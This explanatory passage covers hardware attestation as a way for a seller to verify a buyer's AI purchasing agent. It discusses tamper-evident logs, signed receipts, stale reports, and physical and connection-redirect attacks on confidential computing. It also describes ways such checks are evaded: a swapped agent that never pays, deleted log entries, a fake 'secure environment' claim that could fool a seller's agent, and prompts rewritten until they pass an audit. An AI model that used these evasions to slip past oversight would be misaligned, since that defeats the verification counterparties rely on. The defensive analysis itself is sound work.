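Attestation can also make an agent's log more credible. An ordinary log comes from the same software that the seller is unsure about. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) compares an ordinary log to a logbook kept by a plane's crew, and hardware attestation to a sealed flight recorder. He links the log to the attestation by putting a hash of the recorded outcome and a fresh nonce into a hardware-signed report.

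In a small test, Sokolov's system accepted a correct report and flagged one with a changed model measurement. It also marked an old report as expired and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. The test used a simulated security chip and a placeholder instead of a real model's hash, so it demonstrates the method but not the security of any hardware. Sokolov adds that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker and whoever checks the reports.

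A log can also mislead by leaving things out. Nguyen and Husain link each signed entry to the one before it, which exposes a changed or missing entry in the middle. Their system can't detect when somebody deletes the last few entries, because nothing records how long the log should be. A buyer could remove Friday's refusal this way.

For actions that leave the protected hardware, *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts signed by the service that receives the request. The buyer's agent never holds the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt from the bank. If the agent claims it sent the payment but the bank's system failed, the seller can ask for the receipt, although a signed receipt can still contain a mistake.

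### The right agent can still refuse

Suppose tests suggest that the inspected agent pays 95% of the time, but the seller thinks there is a 20% chance that the buyer will run a different agent that never pays. The chance of payment is then 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, which is too low for the seller to ship its goods. Attestation that ruled out a swap would raise the chance to 95%, and the seller would ship. But if tests had shown that the inspected agent itself pays only 76% of the time, even perfect attestation would not raise that chance.

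Tests can also run inside the hardware, so that the signed report covers their results as well as the hash. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system for attesting the properties of large models. For private code, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model reads the code inside a trusted execution environment and releases only a score, tied to the code's hash. A similar audit of the buyer's prompt could replace the trusted auditor described earlier, without anyone outside the hardware reading the prompt. But the auditing model might miss a cleverly worded instruction, and a buyer who can repeat the audit could keep rewriting the prompt until it passes.

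Reports also go out of date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats a successful check as evidence that a system launched in the approved state. The inspection rule that the agent wrote for itself on Wednesday would not change the measurement taken at launch. A new report on Friday could cover the changed memory, but it would come after the truck had arrived.

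Another approach is to check at run time whether an agent's actions stay within declared limits. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "behavioral attestation". Like the gate described earlier, it can stop an agent from exceeding its authority but can't make it pay.

If the seller also uses an agent, ordinary code should check the reports. A language model works the same way inside and outside protected hardware, so any evidence about its surroundings has to reach it through its context, as *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) notes. The buyer could write "I am running in a secure environment", and the seller's agent might believe it.

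### When the buyer owns the machine

Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that attackers with physical access to a server can break current Intel and AMD protections, and with them Nvidia's GPU attestation (SecurityWeek; The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). Intel (2025) says its products are not meant to withstand the physical attacks reported that year. Few buyers would go to such trouble for a bank account worth $50,000, but one agent might control thousands of payments. The seller should prefer a machine in the data centre of a cloud company with no stake in the deal, although it then has to trust that company's staff.

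The hardware also can't stop the buyer from switching off the server, so the agreement would still need the rule described earlier, which gives the $50,000 to a neutral third party after a shutdown.

The seller also needs to know that it is talking to the machine it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, showing that an attacker could redirect a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented this. The attack could expose whatever the seller sends. A report that contains the hash of the agent's email would still help the seller check where the email came from, unless the attacker had obtained a genuine signing key.

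### What businesses can use today

Protected hardware is already on the market. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia began shipping a GPU with these protections in 2023, and by 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI on their cloud services. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp uses attestation, and it is one of the systems that Sardar's research found vulnerable.

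Independent checking is also available commercially. In Secret Network Foundation's press release *Verification by Default* (2026), the company SCRT Labs says that all its SecretVM virtual machines now provide attestation tokens signed by Intel, so users don't have to rely on the host's own claims. Each token contains a fingerprint of the certificate that secures the connection. SCRT Labs says this is designed to prevent impersonation, but Sardar's results give reason to test that claim.

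These products can attest a virtual machine, and a buyer could run an agent inside one. Recording each action together with proof that the right person authorised it is still a research problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists it as a gap and calls adapting the hardware to language-model agents a significant engineering challenge. Omega is a prototype, and Proof-of-Guardrail was demonstrated with a Telegram chatbot. Agent Trust Infrastructure is available as free software, but without the hardware reports. A buyer who wanted to offer the seller an attested purchasing agent today could rent the machine, but would have to write its own code to measure the prompt, adapters and memory.
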